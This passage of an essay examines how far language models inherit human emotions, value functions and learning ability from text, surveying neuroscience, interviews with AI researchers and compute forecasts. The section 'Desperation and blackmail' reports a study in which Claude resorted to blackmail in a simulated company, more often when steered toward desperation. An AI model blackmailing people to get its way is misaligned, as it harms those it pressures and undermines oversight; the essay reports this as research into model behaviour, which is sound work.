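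Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, judging each one by what the player had experienced so far. Deck B's huge loss comes on the ninth card, so a player who has drawn eight cards from it is $800 ahead and has no reason to avoid it. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the two best decks. They tended to report the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, and nearly all who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice.

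This shows only that the choices can be explained without unconscious feelings. As Maia and McClelland acknowledged, it doesn't show that players used their conscious knowledge to choose. The sweating is ambiguous too, because the bad decks also had the most variable payoffs. In a version of the game where the good decks had the most variable payoffs, people sweated more before choosing a good deck.

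Maia and McClelland had not measured sweating. Fernie and Tunney (2013) did so when they repeated the experiment with 32 people in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before that point their anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the difference in anticipatory sweating was never statistically significant in the 1997 experiment. However, even before they understood the game, players who later came to understand it reacted more strongly to losses from the bad decks than to losses from the good ones. This is unsurprising because the bad decks' losses were larger, but it fits the idea that feelings help people learn from an outcome, even if they don't warn them before a choice.

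Healthy players were not especially good at the game either. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted how often the students drew from each deck. Those who answered the original questions drew an average of 27 cards from deck B and 28 from deck D, although B loses money overall and D makes it. Both decks win nine times out of ten. Chiu and colleagues conclude that frequent wins attracted the players, which neither good intuition nor a good understanding of the decks would explain.

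The Iowa group replied that its hypothesis rests mainly on evidence from the patients, and that knowledge can't be all that matters if patients who know which decks are bad still choose them. Maia and McClelland proposed instead that the patients have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, patients did about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answered that abandoning a choice requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself emotional. The two sides now largely agree about what the patients can't do, but disagree about whether to call the missing part an emotion.

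Later studies of groups of patients support the narrower description. Messimeris and colleagues found consistent evidence that people with this damage are slow to update what something is worth to them. In one experiment, patients who had eaten their fill of a food kept choosing the symbols that stood for it. But patients enjoyed winning money as much as other people did, and could still make decisions readily, though their preferences varied more from one occasion to the next. EVR's indecision over restaurants is therefore not typical. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, a study of 17 patients with damage in or near this region, even reports improved decision making.

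Damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, structures deep in the brain, has a more drastic effect on motivation. Patients with this damage stop adjusting their effort to the size of the reward.

### Feelings as a value function

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever described a similar case to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. He remembered reading about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. This sounds like EVR with some details changed, though the studies of patients don't show a loss of all feeling.

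Sutskever suggested that emotions might be part of a value function, which estimates how well a task is going while it is still under way. On this view, evolution built the function into people, and it might be necessary for getting anything done. Patel asked whether a model wouldn't learn such a function implicitly in pretraining. Sutskever thought it could, but said "it's not 100% obvious".

To see what a value function saves, suppose a model works on a proof for 10,000 steps and receives a reward of 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the proof fails, simple reinforcement learning makes every one of the 10,000 steps less likely next time, including the good ones. Now suppose the model also has an estimate V of its chance of success. Training can then judge each step by how much it changed that estimate:

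change = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Say the model starts with a 30% chance of success and takes a wrong turn that lowers it to 5%. That step gets −0.25, and steps that made no difference get 0. If the chance later falls to 0, the remaining changes add up to −0.05. The total is −0.30, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial estimate of 0.30. So a value function assigns credit and blame to the steps that deserve them before the task is over, without adding to the total reward.

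This is why Sutskever could concede that anything people do with a value function they can do without one, "just more slowly". Over enough attempts, wrong turns will appear more often in failures than in successes, and training will discourage them. But this can take a long time. A scientist who learned only from finished projects might get thirty lessons in a career. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes 10,000 steps to complete. A model that tries them in random order will go through 4.5 dead ends on average. It wastes 45,000 steps if it pursues each dead end to the end, but only 4,500 if it can recognise one after 1,000 steps.

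The estimate also has to be reasonably accurate, or the model will abandon good ideas. Patel mentioned that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had thought it might be too hard to judge unfinished reasoning, since a wrong idea is often followed by a correction. Sutskever was confident that neural networks could learn to judge it. He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

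His best example of a human value function is a teenager learning to drive. The learner gets no score for each turn of the wheel but can immediately tell how badly the driving is going, and is ready to drive after about ten hours. A text on driving would hardly mention this sense, because learners don't need to be taught it.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* accepts the analogy but argues that an emotion carries more information than a single number and can point to something a person has missed. Fear and disappointment might lower an estimate by the same amount but call for different responses. The post also suggests that a system sufficiently aware of its circumstances might not need emotions, whereas a person who has always relied on them will be in trouble if they disappear. EVR had relied on his for decades, so his case may show what a human brain can't lose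 in adulthood, which is different from what a mind needs if it develops without emotions from the start.

The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that overwhelming evidence counts against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions, and criticises Damasio for reviving the idea to explain decisions. If the brain can work out what an option is worth without signals from the rest of the body, a computer may be able to do so too.

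### Drives that come from elsewhere in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more general theory of where human motives come from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and starts life with almost no knowledge, rather like an untrained neural network. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution specified its functions in detail. It rewards the learning system for some outcomes and punishes it for others.

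Byrnes uses this to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with similar brain structures. A squirrel's steering system might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward winning the respect of others. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many such signals, each training a different part of the cortex.

In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires derive directly or indirectly from these innate drives, including the desires for compassion and justice. But the steering system has no concept of justice or money, so a wish to get out of debt comes from innate drives combined with what a person has learned about banks, shame and the future. People can write about the wish because they are aware of it, but they have no access to the rules by which the brainstem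 assigns rewards, so they can't write those down.

The text a model is trained on records adults' desires but not the reward function that produced them. Different reward functions could lead to much the same writing. Someone might work late out of curiosity, fear of the boss or a wish to avoid going home, and the finished report could be identical. The difference would show only if circumstances changed, for example if the boss left the company.

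Byrnes's theory combines findings from many areas of neuroscience, and closer study may show that the two systems are less sharply separated than he proposes. The argument about text depends only on the weaker claim that some of what motivates people is innate and that they can't inspect it.

### Desperation and blackmail

A model might describe a motive, act as if it had one, or have a signal that guides its learning as a motive guides a person's. Current chatbots can describe motives, though Chlapanis and colleagues found that they mention inner states much less often than people do. The best evidence about how emotion affects chatbots' behaviour comes from a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic.

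*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had stories written about characters in particular emotional states, without naming the emotion. They found 171 patterns in the model's internal activity, each of which went with a particular emotional state. They then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while the model was working. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without these changes. This rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered the model in the opposite direction.

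*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that a model had similar patterns for similar emotions, and that the main differences between the patterns corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions were. The model tracked the current speaker's emotions separately from those of the other person in the conversation. Changing the patterns changed the model's preferences.

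One criticism is that such patterns are easy to find. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that the average of a text's word embeddings, similar to those that predicted the Chinese ratings, also indicates its emotion. A story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate", but if he has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, the words describing those events indicate the emotion. In another set of texts, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about a point. The original stories were not available, so this tests the method rather than Claude. The criticism also doesn't affect the blackmail result, because word averages can't explain why changing a pattern changes what a model does.

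Goldenberg and Gross object that these patterns do too little to count as emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions, prepares the body to act, and takes a while to fade. Claude performs a fixed computation for each word, whatever pattern is active, so they think the patterns change only what it writes. They also find it suspicious that each emotion has one consistent pattern in Claude, because the brain activity that accompanies fear varies a lot between people and occasions.

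Goldenberg and Gross's point about processing seems too strong. They infer from the network's design that its attention doesn't narrow, but the weight such a network gives to earlier words depends on its internal activity, so a "desperate" pattern could well change that weight. A model that reasons in writing can also use more or fewer words on a problem, even though each word takes the same computation. Goldenberg and Gross say that lasting changes of this sort would persuade them. Researchers could look for such changes by checking whether a model with the "desperate" pattern gives up sooner or ignores more of its instructions.

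The results show that Claude can act as if it had an emotion, but not whether the emotion is its own. The patterns for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those from stories about other people, so strengthening the "desperate" pattern may make the model write what a desperate character would do. This distinction hardly matters to someone being blackmailed. It matters more for judging how much of human emotion a model inherits from text, because a model can play a desperate character without any internal signal that its own work is going badly.

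Consistent preferences raise the same problem. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models ranked the outcomes more consistently. If one of these models prefers A to B and B to C, it usually prefers A to C, which some patients with frontal damage fail to do. But a model that imitates a person with settled tastes would also give consistent answers. Its choices show how it answers questions about outcomes, so a more useful test is whether it will work harder to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

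### A sense of how the answer is going

There is more direct evidence for something like a value function. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start with a reason to expect one. For an idealised decision-maker,

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is how well things can be expected to go after that action, V(s) is how well they can be expected to go overall, and τ measures how random the choices are. A model that learns to predict the choices therefore learns something about value.

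The formula also shows the limits of imitation. Adding 10 to both Q and V leaves all the probabilities the same. A chess player who is winning easily and one who is losing badly might choose between their moves with identical probabilities, so someone who predicts the moves perfectly may still not know who is winning. A model can learn that from other parts of the text, such as the result of the game or a comment that black is in trouble. Text provides less of this information about activities that people describe only when they succeed.

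The researchers tested whether real models contain such an estimate. They trained a small network to predict, from a model's internal activity before it wrote anything, whether its answer would be correct. By removing inputs to this network, they found that less than 1% of the model's neurons (individual numbers in its internal state) predicted success about as well as all of them. The predictions were only moderately accurate at the start of an answer and better by the end.

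Next they set these neurons to zero. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, doing this to 1% of the neurons in a single layer reduced accuracy on competition mathematics from 75% to 20%, averaged across the four layers tested. Silencing a random 1% made almost no difference. With the chosen neurons silenced in one layer, the model still answered factual questions about as well as before, so the damage was not general.

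Other neurons tracked changes in the chance of success. Their activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. The researchers call them dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

Xu and colleagues describe the silencing experiments as preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may just be unusually active ones, whose loss would disrupt any long calculation. The Qwen model had also been through reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the experiments can't show that pretraining alone produces these neurons. A teenager who senses that they took a corner badly takes the next one better, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers questions. The model may register that a step went wrong, and even change course, but it won't be better at the same problem tomorrow unless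 a developer uses that signal to train it.

### Rewards that people design

Language models can do well without human feelings on the Iowa gambling task, which made the role of feelings in decision-making famous. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested several models on the task, and all of them scored significantly higher than people. They learned faster from each card and stuck more closely to the option that looked best. The task has been in the psychological literature since 1994, so the models may have drawn on descriptions of it in their training data. It is also an easy case, because every card immediately shows its result in dollars, while EVR's choice of restaurant had no score.

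Byrnes thinks that some innate drives may be necessary for intelligence. His main candidate is curiosity, at least early in learning, when a system knows too little to see why new information would be useful. Later it can seek information because it has learned that information is useful. He doesn't think social instincts such as guilt and affection are necessary, since some people seem to lack them and are still highly capable. He expects developers to give AI systems drives unlike any animal's, and considers this dangerous because such systems would be capable without having human motives.

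A model that starts with pretraining may need curiosity less than the systems Byrnes has in mind, because people have already collected and written down so much that is worth knowing. They chose what to write about based on their interests, so the model benefits from their curiosity whether or not it acquires the drive itself.

Training with designed rewards has made models much better at mathematics. The Claude agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished the task without any known equivalent of ambition. However, they used Lean to check their steps, and this external check provided much of what a value function would.

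Rewards are harder to design for work that nobody can check step by step. Sutskever suspects that developers base training tasks on the tests they want their models to pass. He compares the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. In late 2025, models could win such competitions, yet when asked to fix a bug, they could introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Human drives are useful partly because they apply to situations that nobody prepared for. Sutskever thinks they do so because they are simple, though they can also mislead, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

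Text may still help here. Developers already use models to judge other models' work, and a model that can describe what would annoy a careful editor can give a low mark to a draft that contains it. The mark then serves as a reward based on what the judge has learned about human motives, even if it has no motives of its own. But the judge would also learn people's mistaken theories about themselves. If it relied on what readers of *Rabbit, Run* reported, for instance, it would give Updike extra credit for describing a messy crib, even though the description had no effect on them.

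## How much of evolution's work remains to be done

People are born with drives they can't inspect and brains that learn quickly from little data. Developers who start from human text have to get the equivalent of both from somewhere. Whether text already supplies most of what they need depends on what one thinks evolution provided: knowledge, a way of acquiring knowledge, or some of each.

### Ghosts and zebras

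In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining is a "crappy evolution," a practical substitute for a process developers don't know how to repeat. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have built the skill in. Developers can instead train models to imitate internet documents, which gives the models enough built-in knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to work on. Karpathy calls such systems "ghosts" rather than animals because they begin by imitating human documents instead of evolving.

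Part of his evidence came from his early work at OpenAI on a program meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The program learned from scratch, and it got almost no rewards to learn from because random key presses rarely achieve anything. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which makes them much more competent. Training on text evidently provided much of what the earlier program lacked.

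Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. A baby born in Japan and raised in Brazil will grow up speaking Portuguese, so it inherited a way to learn languages rather than a particular language.

Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures for finding and continuing patterns, which it can apply to material it has never seen. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns from the text it is given while its parameters stay the same. For example, a network trained on lists of number pairs can read "1, 5; 2, 7; 3, 9; 4", infer that the rule is to double and add three, and answer 11. Karpathy recalled research on such a network, whose inner workings resembled gradient training. That network had trained on number pairs rather than human text, but it shows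 that training on prediction can produce a way of learning. He also suspects that having so many memorised facts holds models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

In-context learning doesn't last, however. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes of temporary data for each token of a prompt, about 35 million times as much. Storing data isn't the same as learning from it, but the difference fits Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its prompt. The temporary data are gone when the conversation ends, so pretraining seems to have produced only part of what Patel says evolution provides.

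### 775 megabytes

Patel based his objection partly on the size of the genome, which he put at three gigabytes. It is actually smaller. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

(Three gigabytes is roughly what the sequence takes up if each letter gets a whole byte. People carry two copies, but the copies are nearly identical.)

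The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between some 86 billion neurons. It takes about 36 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion, so a list of where every connection leads would fill about 450 terabytes. That is almost 600,000 times the size of the genome, which has one bit for every 16,000 connections.

So Patel is right that the genome can't be a wiring list and must be something more compact, such as rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections with experience.

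Evolution could still have passed on some knowledge, even if the calculation is right. A short rule can lay out a huge number of connections if the same arrangement repeats. A newborn zebra can run, and whatever enables it to do so has to fit into a genome about the same size as ours.

The size of the genome is also a poor guide to how hard its contents would be to find, or how long evolution had to search for them. In the parity problem, 25 bits are enough to record which ten of the 30 positions count, yet ordinary training on the answers fails to find those positions.

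The genome also shouldn't be compared directly with a trained model, whose parameters correspond to an educated brain, including everything it has memorised. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama model takes up 140 gigabytes, as much as 180 genomes, but that doesn't mean it inherited more than a baby does.

### Squirrels and seal hunters

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, rejects imitation as a foundation. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that knowledge is about what will happen if you do something, and that you can check it by doing it. A language model instead learns what a person would say. Sutton denies that this gives it even a useful first guess about the truth, because nothing in its training makes one remark right and another wrong.

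Patel answered that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. He noted that models trained this way had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because proofs can be found by computation, while facts about the world have to be learned from consequences.

Sutton may be right that pretraining by itself has no goal, but its results can still be useful to a system that gets a goal later. Llama 3, for example, reasoned better after reinforcement learning when it had first trained on more text. Robots are a harder test for Patel's side because they have to deal with physical consequences, but they also do better when they start from networks trained on text and images.

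Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that methods which build in human knowledge do well at first and then lose to general methods that make better use of computation. He told Patel that nothing in principle prevents developers from starting with human knowledge and then moving on. In practice, he said, people become attached to it and others overtake them. If this happens to language models, the inherited share will have been a convenient starting point that a later system may do without.

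Sutton also thinks people pay attention to the wrong part of the mind. "If we understood a squirrel," he said, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and language is a "small veneer" on top. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work all this out alone, so each generation must begin by copying its elders. Sutton agreed, but still considered copying a small addition to trial and error.

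The two disagree less about how people learn than about which part of human intelligence is hard to build. Patel himself remarked that every mammal keeps learning throughout its life, which AI systems don't do, while AI systems can do mathematics that almost no animal can. We would expect this if text supplied much of what is distinctive to human intelligence and little of what humans share with other animals.

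### Learning that dies with the animal

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gives culture a much larger role. His essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* criticises the idea that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability because humans did. In most species, he writes, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, and it passes on only its genes. Humans also pass on what they learn by teaching their children.

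Pope illustrates the difference with rough numbers. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survived in their culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Nobody knows how to check that assumption, though Pope suspects the brain's update is worth more.

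Pope's argument changes what the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP represents. Most of that computation took place in animals whose learning was lost when they died. On Cotra's figure for the human brain, one person performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, but natural selection acts only on how many children they have. AI developers have no reason to work this way. They tune their methods on small models and then put most of their computation into one large run, instead of training millions of models from scratch and keeping only the designs of the best. Pope mentions a training method that did nest one level of learning inside another. Later researchers removed nearly all the computation from the inner level and got about the same results.

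If culture accounts for most of what separates modern people from their ancestors, a library contains much of what a developer needs. But seal hunters passed on their skills by demonstration, so even culture is only partly written down. Squirrels can't learn from a library, so some biological difference must allow people to, even if, as Pope thinks, that difference built up smoothly as brains grew larger and more efficient.

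### Old skills and new ones

Ilya Sutskever suggested that the age of a skill indicates how much of people's ability to learn it is inherited knowledge. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. He told Patel that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and can't have seen many. Evolution may have prepared his visual system so thoroughly that a few examples were enough. Similar preparation for movement would explain why people learn new movements faster than robots.

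Mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them. If people still learn such things reliably and from few examples, Sutskever concluded, they may "have just better machine learning, period". That would mean models inherit less of evolution's work from text, because text records what people have learned but not how their brains changed as they learned it.

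The obvious objection is that new skills reuse old brain circuits. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet much the same patch of the visual cortex responds to written words in practised readers of any language. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling, and believes that reading took over circuits that evolved for recognising objects. Mathematics may similarly rely on a sense of quantity and space that many animals have. A programmer who pictures a list as a row of boxes relies partly on a visual system that evolved long before programming.

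People also made mathematics and programming languages for other people to learn. If a notation was too hard to follow, nobody adopted it. Some of what looks like excellent general learning may therefore be ordinary learning from well-designed material.

A better test would use a task unlike anything people have ever needed to do, and one that nobody designed for them. Learning hidden parities is such a task, and a person who saw only the bits and the answers would presumably do as badly as the networks did. This suggests that human learning is quick only for certain kinds of pattern. Still, if the brain's preparation helps with calculus, chess and Python, it is hard to distinguish from a better learning method. The objection weakens Sutskever's conclusion about why people learn well, but developers still have to explain how to get the same effect.

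### Fewer words, less computation

People learn much more efficiently than language models, whether measured by text or by computation. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 25,000 times as much text as the 400 million words that a 20-year-old has taken in at most. Cotra's "lifetime anchor", an estimate of the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, is 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the same sort of mistakes. He also suggested that neurons may compute more than researchers assume, in which case the FLOP comparison overstates human efficiency.

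Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* finds most of the usual explanations weak. One is that children choose what to learn next, but children also watch the same video hundreds of times. Another is that they have bodies, but training on robot data has not made models better at other things, while training on other data has mostly helped with robotics. A third is that evolution found an exceptional design. But researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, and none does better than the standard method for training networks. Human brains look like enlarged primate brains, and the search for major new mutations behind human intelligence has failed.

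Developers might have to find a special invention if human intelligence depended on one, but they already know what to do if it comes mostly from brain size. The evidence can't rule out an older invention that people share with monkeys or squirrels, though, and in that case Sutton would be right about where to look.

Gwern also notes that networks don't always need enormous amounts of data. Models can learn something of an unfamiliar language from a single book in the prompt. When researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of networks, the networks seemed about as good at learning from limited experience. He proposes that networks usually need more data than brains because of how developers train them. The brain has perhaps a thousand times as many connections as GPT-3 had parameters, and larger networks learn more from each example. So he would train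 far larger models on small, varied collections of text, with bigger adjustments at each step. He calls the proposal speculative. If it worked, developers could reproduce the way of learning that text fails to record without anything like a rerun of evolution, though they would have to train models differently and pay for some expensive trial runs.

### 200 billion training runs

If developers had to rerun even a small part of evolution's search, the computation required would be far beyond current training runs. An inherited share of 99.9% would leave 0.1% of 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^38 FLOP, or 200 billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a single run would reach 10^38 FLOP in about 16 years. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center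 can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that site would need nearly two billion years to perform 10^38 FLOP, about three times as long as nervous systems have existed.

Training runs are smaller than many people assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a statement on 4 December by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. The largest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them and 1.5 × 10^27 for a run planned for January. Even that run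 would fall short of 10^38 FLOP by a factor of 67 billion.

Something must be wrong with a calculation that puts developers this far from their goal while their models prove famous theorems. It prices every missing part at what evolution spent on it:

remaining cost = (1 − inherited share) × 10^41 FLOP

A developer would instead add up the cheapest way of getting each missing part:

remaining cost = Σ_i min(search_i, recording_i, simulation_i, reinforcement learning_i, design_i)

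Here i indexes the missing parts, and "min" selects the listed method that takes the least work. The work evolution did to produce a part affects the total only if nobody can find another way to get that part.

Suppose the missing 0.1% consists of ten equal parts, each of which took evolution 10^37 FLOP, and developers can get nine of them with 10^26 FLOP each, by recording people, say, or by practice in a simulator. If the tenth requires a repeat of evolution's search, the total is still about 10^37 FLOP, and the nine shortcuts have reduced it only about tenfold. If the tenth has a similar shortcut, the total is 10^27 FLOP, or two runs the size of Grok 4. Whether the remaining work is feasible therefore depends almost entirely on the part that needs the most compute.

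We know that shortcuts existed for the abilities that models already have. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models used less than 10^26 FLOP to learn enough of what text leaves out about mathematics and programming to be useful. That is a thousand-trillionth of the evolution anchor. It excludes failed experiments and the earlier models that helped, but multiplying by a thousand to cover them gives only 10^29 FLOP.

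This evidence doesn't extend to abilities that models lack. The way people learn is the part most likely to have no shortcut, because text doesn't record it and a program can't easily check whether a proposed learning method is good. A method that helps someone learn over decades might look ordinary after an hour. If each test required simulating a childhood, at Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with 10^28 FLOP available could run 10,000 tests. Evolution had vastly more trials, but its changes were random rather than guided by the results of earlier trials.

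Ten thousand trials may or may not be enough when people or models choose each one understanding what went wrong in the last. Sutskever believes that the method can be found, since human beings show that one exists, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Researchers could also, in principle, study brains and copy their method. But Gwern observes that detailed maps of brains have had no effect on leading AI systems, which is a reason not to count on copying.

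### A share of what?

The 0.1% in this calculation also has no clear meaning, because there is no agreed unit for measuring what evolution produced. Computation is one possible unit, and time is another. Moravec's figure of 100,000 years for the kind of reasoning chess requires is about 0.02% of the time since the first neurons. If text passed on everything that evolved in that period and nothing older, a model would inherit 0.02% by this measure, and it might still be able to do a good part of people's desk work.

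Measuring by usefulness has its own problem, because abilities depend on each other. Suppose a task requires both good eyesight and good judgement. Someone who loses either one can no longer do the task at all, so by this measure each accounts for 100% of the ability to do it, and the shares add up to 200%.

Developers can measure how well a model predicts text, but this is an incomplete measure of how much of evolution's work remains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The loss also reflects only the parts of human cognition that affect what people write, so two models could predict text equally well even if one were far better at learning a job or tying a knot.

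The effort needed to recover what is missing is probably the most useful measure, and it is the one forecasters need. But it depends on more than the text. Recovering a skipped step in a proof took less effort once models learned to use proof checkers, though the published proofs hadn't changed. An estimate of the inherited share based on this measure therefore partly reflects the skill of engineers.

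### The anchor in 2026

In a March 2023 survey that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, Cotra's report was the second most common source people deferred to on when transformative AI would arrive. Its evolution anchor now plays very little part in the debate. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain planning over hours to days barely changes the forecast. The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but its conclusions don't depend on the difference.

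The rate of progress had a much larger effect. Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson projected that the effective computation behind AI, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected rates, Davidson's version predicts human-level AI in 2030.

The same rates would cover the factor of 200 billion between Grok 4's training compute and 10^38 FLOP in about 11 years, but only if better algorithms sped up an evolution-like search as much as they speed up training on text. There is no particular reason to expect that, because many of the better algorithms work by learning more from data people have already produced.

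Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the whole approach, partly because he expected a new kind of AI to make such estimates irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had happened by 2026, and progress had mostly followed the measured trends. It reports that most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who think current methods will fail. Anyone who believes that a necessary part of the mind can be found only by repeating evolution's search would belong in that group.
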